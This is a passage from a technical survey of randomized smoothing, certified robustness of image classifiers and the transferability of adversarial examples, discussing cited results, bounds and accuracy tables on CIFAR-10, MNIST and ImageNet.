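The theorem holds for any base model, but the radius is useful only if the model usually classifies noisy images correctly. A conventionally trained network rarely does, because moderately noisy images have almost no overlap with the natural images it learned on. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) found that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet dropped sharply when base models were trained without noise.

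Noise training is the simplest remedy, and Lecuyer and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues both used it, with the same σ as in the vote. It may also account for much of a smoothed model's resistance to attack. *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments in which noise training alone gave some robustness, while smoothing a model trained without noise was ineffective, so the vote's main contribution was the proof of robustness.

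In 2019, Salman and colleagues trained the smoothed model adversarially. They averaged the base model's predicted probabilities over several noisy copies of an image, used PGD to find a perturbation that raised the loss of this average, and trained the base model on noisy copies of the perturbed image. Training on adversarial examples for the base model f alone would not target the smoothed model's errors, because a perturbation that fools f may not change the vote over noisy copies. Other training methods use no attack and instead reward a large certified radius or similar predictions across noisy copies.

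Another option is to clean each noisy copy before classifying it. In denoised smoothing, which Salman and colleagues proposed in 2020, the base model is

f(x + ξ) = classifier(denoiser(x + ξ)).

The theorem holds for any base classifier f, so f can be a denoiser followed by a classifier, and the certificate still applies. The classifier can be an ordinary network that was not trained on noisy inputs.

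Carlini and colleagues then used diffusion models as the denoiser. A diffusion model generates images by starting from pure noise and removing it gradually, so it is trained to remove Gaussian noise at many levels. A noisy copy in smoothing looks just like an image partway through this process. One denoising step at the matching noise level is enough, and both the denoiser and the classifier can be existing pretrained models.

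*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that diffusion models used as denoisers misestimate the noise, so the cleaned images differ from those the classifier was trained on, which hurts the smoothed classifier at larger radii. Retraining the classifier to handle these errors raised certified accuracy at radius 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0% in one comparison.

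DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, also cleans images with a diffusion model but does not certify its predictions. It adds enough Gaussian noise to mask the attacker's perturbation, uses the diffusion model to remove the noise in many small steps, and passes the cleaned image to an ordinary classifier. The prediction is normally based on one purified image. Without a vote over many noisy copies, there is no bound on pA to put into the formula, so the only evidence of robustness comes from testing the defence against attacks.

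A defender can certify a prediction by repeating a similar process enough times. DensePure, a smoothing method, denoises each noisy copy in several steps and takes a majority vote over repeated runs. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, report that DensePure took 52 minutes on one GPU to certify a single ImageNet image with 10,000 noisy copies.

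### Certified accuracy from 2019 to 2026

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Cohen and colleagues reported these results on ImageNet in 2019, using a noise-trained ResNet-50:

| Radius | σ | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 12% | 44% |

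(The summary table also lists 19% at radius 2.0 with σ = 0.5, but 100,000 samples cap the radius at 1.91 for that σ, so the figure probably belongs to the model with σ = 1.) A perturbation of length 1.0 can change one pixel value across its whole range, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each on the 256-level scale.

Diffusion denoisers have raised these figures considerably. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) tested Carlini and colleagues' method on ImageNet with a large off-the-shelf classifier and 10,000 noisy copies per image. They compared it with their own method, which chooses σ separately for each image.

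| Method | Clean | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion denoiser, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Diffusion denoiser, σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| σ chosen for each image | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

At σ = 0.5, certified accuracy at radius 1.0 has risen from 37% to 52.4%, and clean accuracy from 57% to 74.4%. Much of this improvement probably comes from larger networks. The classifier has 305 million weights and the denoiser 552 million, while a ResNet-50 has about 25 million. Certified accuracy at radius 2.0 is 0% because the number of samples limits the radius that can be certified to 1.60.

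Choosing σ for each image needs care because the proof compares two Gaussians of the same width, and an attacker might move the image to a point where the system picks a different σ. Sun and colleagues proved that σ only needs to stay constant within the certified ball. They ensured this by also smoothing the network that chooses σ, and the final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. They report relative gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 over an earlier method that also varies σ, but a fixed σ of 0.5 did better at all three radii. Varying σ does, however, let one system keep high accuracy at small radii and still certify some images at radius 2.0.

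Lei and colleagues avoided the separate denoiser by training a network to produce similar features for the same image at neighbouring noise levels, then fine-tuning it to classify noisy images in a single pass. On ImageNet, they report certified accuracy 5.3% higher on average than Carlini and colleagues' method, and up to 11.6% higher at large radii, with 85 times less computation. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) guides the denoising over several steps while preserving a certificate. It was competitive with Carlini and colleagues' method and DensePure, though on only 250 ImageNet images.

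The main alternatives use no randomness. If the top class's lead in score over the other classes changes by at most K per unit of distance the input moves, a lead of m certifies a radius of m/K. Computing this radius takes one pass through the network, and the guarantee is certain. It is hard to keep K small without badly hurting the network's performance. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built networks of up to two billion weights from operations that never increase the distance between two inputs, such as rotations and shifts of the features.

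At radius 1.0 on ImageNet, their best model reached 22.4% certified accuracy and 41.0% clean accuracy, compared with 52.4% and 74.4% for the diffusion denoiser. At radius 0.14, with different training, it reached 41.2% certified and 57.0% clean accuracy. The two approaches are much closer on CIFAR-10. A LipNeXt model trained with extra synthetic images had 55.8% certified accuracy at radius 0.42 and 92.7% clean accuracy. Denoised smoothing at σ = 0.25 had 57.0% certified accuracy at the slightly larger radius of 0.5, but only 86.6% clean accuracy.

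Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that reducing that chance would take many more samples. Judging by the maximum radius that a given number of samples can certify, the increase seems modest. Cutting the chance from one in a thousand to one in a million requires only twice as many samples for the same maximum radius. With the number of samples fixed at 100,000, the same reduction lowers the maximum from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. Their objection to the amount of computation smoothing requires is stronger.

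### What smoothing costs

Smoothing can lower accuracy even if the base model is perfect. Suppose the inputs lie on a line, and class A occupies an interval of width w with class B on both sides. At the centre of the interval, a noisy copy stays inside with probability 2Φ(w/2σ) − 1, which is below one half if w is less than about 1.35σ. Class B then wins the vote everywhere, so the smoothed classifier never predicts class A. A base model could compensate by labelling a wider region A, but it would then misclassify some class B inputs.

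Gao and colleagues proved that, for some data, a classifier can make no errors before smoothing, but no smoothed classifier can do the same. They also showed that above a critical noise level, models trained with noise cannot fit every labelling of the training set that they could fit without it. This narrows the gap between training and test accuracy, but it can lower both.

Computing time is easier to reduce. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a single GPU, so they tested only 500 images. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, derived how the certified radius and accuracy depend on the number of noisy copies. They conclude that 100 to 1,000 times fewer copies than usual are enough, with little loss. Using fewer copies works best when the radius is well below the cap. For an image with pA = 0.9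 at σ = 0.5, going from 100,000 copies to 1,000 shrinks the radius from 0.63 to about 0.56.

Such savings matter for models that answer in text, because each noisy copy requires generating a whole response. Seferis and colleagues add noise to the image, leave the text prompt unchanged, and use a second model to sort the responses into classes such as harmful and harmless. The vote can then certify that no small change to the image turns a refusal into a harmful answer. The usual bound on pA still holds if the second model errs less than half the time and only by swapping two classes.

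Other methods replace most of the sampling, and some of them weaken the guarantee:

- *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to predict the outcome of the vote. A statistical calibration step turns its output into a conservative bound, so one pass replaces thousands. This pays off when a defender certifies many images with the same base model and noise level.
- Lin and colleagues approximate the network by a linear function around the image and calculate the effect of noise from that. On small devices this was up to 494 times faster, and it needed no noise training. But a linear approximation may be poor at the noise levels that smoothing uses, and the original theorem needs none.
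- Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, use a cheap test in place of the certificate and limit how often it approves a prediction that an attacker has changed. The limit holds on average over many inputs, so it promises nothing about any particular image.

Zargarbashi and colleagues' test reduces the certification step on ImageNet from 1,950 passes to one. The system still needs 50 passes to choose the label, so the total number of passes falls by a factor of 39. In the same experiment, standard smoothing with 2,000 passes and a 95% confidence level had a certified accuracy of 56.1% at radius 0.14, compared with the 41.2% that LipNeXt achieved without sampling.

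### What the certificate covers in a transfer attack

A certificate for a clean image covers every perturbation δ shorter than R, whether it came from FGSM on a surrogate, PGD on the smoothed model itself or no model at all. The proof does not depend on how the attacker found δ, so the defender needs no assumptions about the surrogate's architecture or training.

The defender may receive an image that an attacker has already altered. The certificate still helps, because distance is symmetric. If the received image has a certified radius of 0.64 and the attacker moved it by less than that, the model gives the original image the same label. That label may be wrong, since the model can misclassify the original too.

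Certified accuracy is a lower bound, so accuracy under real attacks should be higher. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) found that it was higher in every comparison with transferred attacks, but measured accuracy under attack only on inputs the model had already classified correctly.

The certificate uses l2 distance, while most transfer experiments use an l∞ budget. An attacker who changes each of d pixel values by ε moves the image an l2 distance of ε√d, and √d is about 388 for a 224 × 224 colour image. The table gives the largest l2 change that each l∞ budget allows.

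| l∞ budget | CIFAR-10 image | 224 × 224 colour image |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.22 | 1.5 |
| 4/255 | 0.87 | 6.1 |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 12.2 |
| 16/255 | 3.48 | 24.3 |

At the perturbation limit of 16/255 in Wang and colleagues' transfer benchmark, FGSM perturbations have an L2 norm of about 24 (slightly less where pixels reach black or white). The ImageNet certificates above stop at a radius of 3. Certifying a radius of 24.3 with 100,000 samples would require a σ of at least 6.4, over six times the range from black to white. Even with unlimited samples, certifying that radius at σ = 1 would require the base model's error rate in noise to be below 10⁻¹³⁰.

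The two measures are closer on CIFAR-10. Certifying a budget of 8/255 takes a radius of 1.74, and the best method in Sun and colleagues' comparison had 8.8% certified accuracy at 1.75. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network scored 50.0% under PGD at this budget, but a stronger attack could lower that figure. No attack within the budget can push the smoothed model's accuracy below 8.8%, apart from the small chance of a false certificate.

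### Why high dimension hurts, and some replies

Dividing an l2 radius by √d gives the l∞ radius that it guarantees. On a 224 × 224 colour image, an l2 radius of 1.0 guarantees only 0.66/255 per pixel, less than one step on the 256-level scale. With Gaussian noise, the class probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger l∞ radius, because Cohen and colleagues' theorem is tight for perturbations in every direction, including those that change all pixels equally.

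Other noise distributions do not solve the problem. In 2020, Blum and colleagues proved that any noise that guarantees an l∞ radius of ε for every base model must have a standard deviation of at least order ε√d in almost every pixel, where d is the number of pixels. As d grows, the noise eventually overwhelms the image.

This limit can apply even when the formula for the certified radius does not contain the dimension d. For example, *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) lists an l∞ radius of λ · log(1/(2(1 − pA))) for noise with density proportional to exp(−‖z‖∞/λ). But the largest pixel change in a typical draw of this noise is about dλ, so the noise grows with the dimension. For a fixed amount of noise per pixel, the certified l∞ radius shrinks in proportion to 1/d, faster than it does with Gaussian noise.

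Cohen and colleagues reply, in part, that higher-resolution images can tolerate more noise. Going from 56 × 56 to 224 × 224 pixels replaces each pixel with 16, and averaging 16 independent noise values reduces their standard deviation fourfold. The larger image should therefore stay as recognisable with four times the noise, and its l2 radius can grow by the same factor. But √d also grows fourfold, so the guaranteed l∞ radius stays the same. Higher resolution therefore helps against attackers with a fixed l2 budget but not against those with a fixed l∞ budget.

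Hong and colleagues add more noise to some pixels than to others. If pixel i has noise multiplier sᵢ, the certificate covers every perturbation δ for which the vector with entries δᵢ/sᵢ is shorter than the usual radius. The certified region is therefore an ellipsoid, wide where the model tolerates a lot of noise and narrow where it needs fine detail. They report up to 182.6% higher certified accuracy at large radii than earlier smoothing methods, a relative gain on accuracies that are usually low. The size of the largest l2 ball inside the ellipsoid still depends on the smallest multiplier, so the guarantee is weakest against attacks concentrated on the least noisy pixels.

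## Why adversarial examples transfer, and what noise changes

Most transfer attacks use perturbations far larger than any certified radius, so a certificate rarely shows whether an example made on one model will fool another. Transfer depends on how the two models' decision boundaries lie around the image. If the boundaries are nearly flat there, a simple inequality predicts whether the example will transfer, and noise can change every quantity in it except the attacker's limit on perturbation size.

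### A condition for transfer

Suppose an attacker moves an image a distance ε along the surrogate's loss gradient, and the target's boundary is a plane at distance d. The target's own gradient points straight at that plane. If θ is the angle between the two gradients, the image moves ε·cosθ towards the target's boundary, and the rest of the movement runs parallel to it. The example transfers when

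ε · cosθ > d.

The cosine is the gradient alignment. Two random directions in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.018, so a perturbation with even a modest alignment moves the image much further towards the boundary than random noise of the same length.

The numbers in this table are invented for illustration, with a perturbation of length 0.6.

| Target | Gradient alignment | Boundary distance | Movement towards the boundary | ε needed to fool it |
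|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Noise-trained | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 1.17 |

The example fools the ordinary target but not the noise-trained one, and the attacker would have to lengthen the perturbation to about 1.17 to fool both. Most of the difference between the two targets comes from the boundary distance. Raising the distance alone would put the required length at 0.88, while lowering the alignment alone would put it at 0.67.

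The noise-trained model is less robust than its resistance to transferred attacks suggests. It withstands a transferred perturbation of length 0.6, but an attack along its own gradient would succeed at any length above 0.35.

Distances and angles vary from image to image. A noise-trained model should mostly resist examples that barely cross the ordinary model's boundary or follow a direction peculiar to the surrogate. Examples that fool both models should be those with long perturbations, those made from images close to both boundaries, and those whose direction raises both losses. Szegedy and colleagues' early results fit the prediction about length, since their perturbations transferred far more often when enlarged without a change of direction.

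The condition can also be checked roughly against real measurements. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, found an average alignment of 0.141 between a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16, both trained normally on CIFAR-10. Multiplying this by the largest l2 norm that each l∞ budget allows estimates how far the perturbation moves an image towards VGG-16's boundary. The success rates are for PGD examples computed on the ResNet-18, and may include a few images that VGG-16 already misclassified.

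| l∞ budget | Longest l2 perturbation | Estimated movement | Attack success rate on VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 42.3% |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.25 | 71.4% |
| 16/255 | 3.48 | 0.49 | 90.6% |

Roth and colleagues measured an average boundary distance of 0.27 on CIFAR-10. If VGG-16 is similar, about half of the examples should transfer at a budget slightly above 8/255, but the real halfway point is nearer 5/255. The estimate has the right order of magnitude but somewhat understates transfer. One likely reason is that PGD recomputes its direction at every step, while the alignment describes only the starting point.

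### Gradient size, alignment and complexity

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, found that transfer depends mainly on the target's own vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity. They defined three measures that affect transfer: the size of the target's input gradient, how closely the two models' gradients align, and how variable the surrogate's loss is.

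The first two follow from a linear approximation of the loss. If g is the target's gradient and θ is the angle between it and the surrogate's gradient, a perturbation of length ε along the surrogate's gradient raises the target's loss by about ε‖g‖cosθ. A white-box attack of the same length would raise it by about ε‖g‖, so alignment, cosθ, is the fraction of the white-box effect that transfers. Gradient size is closely related to boundary distance, because the distance is roughly the rise in loss needed to change the label, divided by ‖g‖.

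The third measure concerns the attack's path. A complex surrogate's loss has many local peaks, and an attack can finish on one that the target doesn't have. This may be why, in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, ten steps of FGSM fooled the surrogate far more often than a single step did, but fooled VGG-16 less often.

Examples often transfer better in one direction than the other. Gradient size can explain this, but alignment cannot, because it is the same in both directions. Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*, trained small MNIST networks to have input gradients of chosen sizes and attacked them with iterated FGSM. With sizes of 0.1 and 0.5, about 82% of examples transferred in each direction. With sizes of 0.1 and 7, examples transferred 77% of the time from the small-gradient network to the large-gradient one,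 but only 14% of the time the other way. These rates count only images that the target had classified correctly.

If noise training makes gradients smaller, adversarial examples from ordinary models should often fail on noise-trained ones, while examples from noise-trained models should transfer well to ordinary ones. Goodfellow and colleagues saw a similar imbalance with adversarial training.

### Bounds on the transfer rate

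The linear condition ignores curvature. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) account for it in *TRS* and prove lower and upper bounds on the probability of transfer. They measure smoothness by the constant β, the maximum rate at which the loss gradient can change with the input. A smaller β means a smoother model, and β = 0 means a linear one.

Zhang and colleagues adapted the lower bound to attacks that aim for any wrong label, and measured curvature only near the data. Their proof gives

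P(transfer) ≥ 1 − α − eₛ − eₜ − [ε(1 + α) − (1 − α)(cₛ − ε√(2 − 2A))] / (ε − cₜ).

The terms are:

- α, the largest probability that the attack fails on the surrogate.
- eₛ and eₜ, the error rates of the surrogate and the target on clean images. They appear because an example counts as transferring only if both models classify the original correctly and the altered image wrongly.
- A, the lowest gradient alignment on any image.
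- cₛ, a minimum distance that a successful attack moves any image along the surrogate's gradient. Curvature in the surrogate's loss lowers it.
- cₜ, a distance along the target's gradient that is enough to fool the target on every image. Curvature in the target's loss raises it.

The square root, √(2 − 2A), is the distance between two unit vectors with cosine similarity A. A perturbation that moves an image by cₛ along the surrogate's gradient therefore moves it by at least cₛ − ε√(2 − 2A) along the target's gradient.

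The bound is very loose. In the best case, the attack never fails on the surrogate, neither model makes mistakes on clean images, the whole perturbation lies along the surrogate's gradient (cₛ = ε), and cₜ, which Zhang and colleagues expect to be small, is zero. The bound is then 1 − √(2 − 2A), which is positive only if A is above 0.5. At A = 0.9 it guarantees 55% transfer. At the measured average of 0.141 it is −31%, which guarantees nothing, although 71% of examples transferred at 8/255. Using the lowest alignment on any image instead would give an even smaller value. Much of the looseness comes from the proof allowing for the unlikely case where the rest of the perturbation pushes the image directly away from the target's boundary.

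The two bounds are more useful for showing how smoothness and gradient alignment interact. Yang and colleagues point out that orthogonal gradients alone don't prevent transfer. Two models could have zigzag boundaries whose segments slope at 45 degrees, with one shifted so that it falls wherever the other rises. Their gradients would be perpendicular almost everywhere, but if the zigzags were tiny, the boundaries would nearly coincide, and any substantial step across one would also cross the other. Smooth models can't have such boundaries, so the upper bound guarantees low transfer only for models that are smooth and have nearly orthogonal gradients.

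Smoothness can therefore help the attacker or the defender, because it makes the alignment at the clean image a better guide to what happens further away. This favours transfer if the gradients agree and hinders it if they don't. The further the image moves, the more it matters that the gradient keeps its direction, and Zhang and colleagues' correlations fit this. Across many surrogates attacking a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, the correlation between alignment and attack success fell from 0.91 at a budget of 4/255 to 0.76 at 16/255, while the correlation between the surrogate's smoothness and attack success rose from 0.54 to 0.75.

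### Changing the alignment directly

Correlations don't show whether alignment causes transfer. In *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, Adam, Duvenaud and colleagues (2018) first found a correlation and then intervened. They inserted autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct their input, at up to three points in LeNet, a small MNIST classifier. They then computed Carlini–Wagner examples on the version with all three autoencoders and tested them on six versions with one or two autoencoders. In three of these versions, alignment with the attacked version was between 0.19 and 0.25, and at most 0.3% of the examples transferred. In the other three, alignment was between 0.65 and 0.77, and 78% to 96% transferred. The linear condition predicts such an abrupt jump for an attack that stops soon after crossing the surrogate's boundary.

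In the intervention, eight pairs of LeNets were trained to have parallel gradients and eight to have orthogonal ones. The median transfer rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the orthogonal pairs. These figures count only examples that would also have evaded a check for disagreement between the two networks.

The 2019 follow-up by Adam and colleagues used 20 pairs of models per setting and kept gradient sizes similar within each pair, to rule out differences in gradient size as an explanation. The ranges below cover both directions of transfer.

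| Gradients trained to be | Iterated FGSM | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 27–31% | 4–5% |
| Parallel | 72–74% | 69–70% |
| Orthogonal | 12–13% | 2% |
| Opposite | 44–49% | 46–49% |

Training pairs of models to have orthogonal gradients roughly halved transfer compared with unconstrained pairs, whose gradient alignment averaged only 0.21. This is good evidence that gradient alignment is a cause of transfer.

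The last row does not fit the linear condition. If the gradients point in opposite directions, an attack on one network should make the other more confident in the correct answer, yet nearly half of the examples transferred. Adam and colleagues suggest that the attack may carry the image over a peak in the second network's confidence and down the other side. In both LeNet experiments, iterated FGSM had an l∞ budget of 1.0, which allows it to set any pixel to any value, so the linear approximation was unlikely to hold.

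Orthogonal gradients also offer little protection against an attacker who has both models. One step along the sum of the two gradients moves the image towards both boundaries. If the gradients are the same size and the boundaries are equally far away, a step that fools both models need only be √2 times as long as a step that fools one.

### What noise should do to each quantity

**Boundary distance and gradient size.** Noise training tends to shrink the loss gradient and move the decision boundary farther from the images, but it guarantees neither for a particular image. Among the noise defences, only a smoothed classifier has a proven minimum distance from an image to the boundary, and this minimum holds regardless of how closely the source and target models' gradients align.

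**Smoothness.** Yun, Weingarten and colleagues (2024), in *The Ultimate Combo*, proved that averaging a model's loss gradient over Gaussian noise makes it smoother. If the gradient is never longer than I, the averaged gradient changes by at most

I · √(2/π) / σ

per unit of distance. (The paper prints σ² in place of σ, but the integral in the proof gives σ.) Doubling the noise halves the limit.

This guarantee covers only short distances. At σ = 0.1 the averaged gradient could change by its maximum length I within 0.125 of the image, while an l∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 allows a perturbation about 14 times as long. The theorem also applies only to a gradient averaged over noise, as in an attack on a surrogate with many noisy copies, and not to a noise-trained network that makes predictions without noise. Such a network is probably smoother than an ordinary one, but this is an expectation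 based on its training loss. Yun and colleagues likewise offer an intuition, supported by experiments, that smoother gradients improve transfer.

The argument that Gaussian noise makes two models' gradients less aligned relies on an analogy with other changes to the training data. Zhang and colleagues propose that training two models on different versions of the data makes their gradients less alike. They tested four ways of altering the data. Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels, cutmix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels, cutout masks part of an image, and label smoothing makes the labels less certain. All four lowered alignment on CIFAR-10, but Gaussian noise wasn't one of them.

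Noise training is most like cutout, because both alter the pixels and keep the label. Cutout had the weakest effect of the four, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that changing the labels matters more. Noise might therefore lower alignment only slightly. However, Kaur and colleagues found that strong noise training, combined with averaging over noise, produces gradients that resemble whole objects, a much more visible change than a small drop in alignment would suggest. Measuring the alignment between ordinary and noise-trained models at several noise levels would show how much noise training affects it.

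Even a large drop in alignment may not stop transfer. The next table lists VGG-16 targets trained in different ways. It shows each target's average alignment with an ordinary ResNet-18 and how often adversarial examples from an ordinary ResNet-18 fooled it.

| Training of the target | Gradient alignment | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cutout | 0.135 | 76.3% |
| Cutmix | 0.056 | 79.5% |
| Mixup | 0.038 | 69.3% |
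| Label smoothing | 0.014 | 72.3% |
| Adversarial, very small budget | 0.131 | 51.3% |

The target trained with label smoothing had almost no alignment with the surrogate, but the attack still fooled it 72% of the time. Perhaps the two models' gradients differ at the clean image and become more alike as the attack changes it. Adversarial training hardly changed the alignment but reduced transfer the most, presumably by moving the decision boundary farther from the images. If noise training makes a target harder to fool by transfer, it may also do so mainly by moving the boundary farther away.

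Alignment also depends on how the attacker trained the surrogate. When both networks were trained with mixup, their alignment was 0.160, compared with 0.038 for a mixup target and an ordinary surrogate. A surrogate trained with noise might also align better with a noise-trained target.

**Noise at test time.** Adding noise just before classification changes neither d nor θ. If the boundary is flat, the target misclassifies the example with probability

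Φ((ε·cosθ − d)/σ).

In the illustrative example, noise of σ = 0.1 lowers the chance of fooling the ordinary target from 100% to 66%. The noise-trained target, which was safe without the noise, makes a mistake 4% of the time. The perturbation length at which the attack succeeds half the time remains d/cosθ, so a slightly longer perturbation cancels most of the benefit.

### Shared fragile features

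Alignment describes how similar two models are but doesn't explain why separately trained networks have similar gradients. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) proposed that images contain many faint patterns that predict the label, which people don't notice and a small perturbation can reverse. Networks trained on similar data learn many of the same patterns, so reversing a pattern to fool one network often fools another.

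Their main experiment altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that a network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, nearly every new label looked wrong. A new network trained only on these images still classified 63% of ordinary test images correctly when the new classes were random, and 44% when each class was always replaced by the next one in the list, so that the visible object consistently indicated the wrong class. The network must have learned something useful from the perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues also found that adversarial examples from the original network most often fooled the architectures that learned most from such a training set.

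This account suggests which patterns a network should stop using when trained with noise. Suppose two classes differ only in the sign of a pattern with l2 length a, so that an attacker needs a perturbation slightly longer than a to reverse it. In noise of standard deviation σ, the best classifier using only this pattern has an error rate of Φ(−a/σ). At σ = 0.25, a pattern of length 0.1 gives the wrong answer 34% of the time, so a noise-trained network gains little by relying on it. A pattern of length 0.5 is wrong only 2% of the time and is still useful. The noise-trained network should therefore resist perturbations that reverse only the weakest patterns, but a perturbation that reverses a pattern of length 0.5 could still fool both it and a network trained without noise.

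Nakkiran (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too* that this account does not explain all adversarial examples. He constructed adversarial examples that fooled the network they came from but hardly transferred, and networks trained on them learned little about the real classes. Some adversarial examples therefore seem to exploit quirks of a single model rather than a general pattern in the data. Ilyas and colleagues replied that their claim allows for such examples. The dispute matters more for white-box attacks than for transfer, because an example that depends on one network's quirks would usually fail on a second network, with or without noise.

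## Transfer attacks against models defended with noise

If noise training moves a model's decision boundary outward, many adversarial examples made on an ordinary network should fail to reach it. Tests since 2017 mostly support this, but the benefit ranges from large to almost nothing, depending on how the attacker made the examples. The published error rates include images that the defended model would have misclassified without any attack.

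### Noise-trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Zantedeschi and colleagues computed adversarial examples on an undefended ResNet, a network with shortcuts that carry values past some of its layers. They then tested the examples on a plain convolutional network, trained with or without noise. They used five attacks:

- FGSM with an l∞ budget of 0.1.
- FGSM with a random start, which adds a little Gaussian noise before the gradient step.
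- DeepFool, which treats the classifier as linear near the image, steps to the closest boundary, and repeats until the label changes.
- The saliency-map attack, which repeatedly changes whichever pixel has the largest effect on the scores.
- The Carlini–Wagner attack.

The table gives accuracy on the transferred examples.

| Attack | MNIST, no defence | MNIST, noise training | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, noise training |
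|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 94.46% | 98.47% | 51.55% | 59.96% |
| FGSM, random start | 40.70% | 80.25% | 57.22% | 71.93% |
| DeepFool | 92.95% | 97.84% | 77.76% | 76.80% |
| Saliency map | 97.95% | 98.96% | 76.85% | 76.45% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 93.10% | 97.87% | 77.79% | 76.61% |

On MNIST, noise training helped against every attack. On CIFAR-10 it helped against both versions of FGSM but lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 1.2 points against the other three attacks.

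Those three attacks stop at or soon after the point where they fool the surrogate. Such a small perturbation rarely reaches another network's decision boundary, so noise training would have few errors to prevent. The CIFAR-10 results support this explanation. Although the three attacks work quite differently, the undefended network's accuracy was between 76.9% and 77.8% under all of them. Each of the six defended versions also had nearly the same accuracy under all three attacks, even though the versions differed from one another by several points. These figures are therefore probably close to each network's accuracy on clean images, which the paper's tables omit.

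If so, the undefended network misclassifies about 22% of clean CIFAR-10 images and the noise-trained one about 23%. On top of these errors, FGSM added about 26 percentage points to the undefended network's error rate and 17 to the noise-trained network's. FGSM with a random start added about 21 and 5 points, respectively. Noise training therefore prevented roughly a third of the errors caused by plain FGSM and three-quarters of those caused by the random-start version. Some of the larger reduction may come from tolerance of noise, because the random start adds Gaussian noise of about the same strength as the training noise.

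The explanation works less well for MNIST, where networks usually classify about 99% of clean images correctly. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner examples lowered the undefended network's accuracy to about 93%, so perhaps 6% of them transferred. This is close to the 4–5% that Adam and colleagues measured for the Carlini–Wagner attack between ordinary MNIST networks. Noise training stopped most of the examples that did transfer.

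The random-start result on MNIST is suspicious because a transferred attack should rarely lower accuracy more than a white-box attack of the same size. The transferred examples reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 40.70%, while FGSM computed from that network's own gradients at a budget of 0.1 reduced it only to 73.88%. The paper states the budget of 0.1 only for plain FGSM, so the random-start examples may have been larger. The comparison between the two networks is still fair, since both received the same images.

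Transfer also looked less dangerous because Zantedeschi and colleagues tested the defences only on the plain network, which was harder to fool by transfer than the ResNet. With no defence on either network, the plain network was 94.46% accurate on MNIST against FGSM examples from the ResNet, while the ResNet was 89.49% accurate against examples from the plain network.

Noise training was not always the best defence, even in these tests. Rounding every MNIST pixel to black or white gave 91.09% accuracy against random-start FGSM, compared with 80.25% for noise training. Rounding works less well on colour photographs. With eight levels per colour on CIFAR-10, it gave 61.83% accuracy, compared with 71.93% for noise training.

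The network did well against transferred examples but was not robust. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated the version with noise training and capped activations 100% of the time, using an existing attack without modification. The attack needed only slightly larger perturbations than it did without the defence.

### Noise on the weights of a trained network

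A defender can also add noise to a network after training it. Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness*, added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the weights of trained networks. The attacker created adversarial examples with full access to the original network, and the defender classified them with a noisy copy. The surrogate and target were therefore unusually similar, since they differed only by the noise.

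The noise hardly affected clean accuracy, which fell from 84.0% to 83.3% on CIFAR-10 and stayed at 99.3% on MNIST. The original networks misclassified almost every Carlini–Wagner example, but the noisy copies classified up to 74.2% of them correctly.

That figure comes from the weakest version of the attack. The Carlini–Wagner attack has a confidence setting, which determines how far the wrong class's score must exceed the others for the attack to succeed. At zero, the attack stops as soon as the label changes. Higher settings push the image further into the wrong class. The table shows the accuracy of the noisy copies as the confidence rises. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one.

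| Confidence | CIFAR-10, untargeted | MNIST, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted | MNIST, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.6% | 74.2% | 69.7% | 66.3% |
| 5 | 63.9% | 58.1% | 8.9% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 48.1% | 45.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
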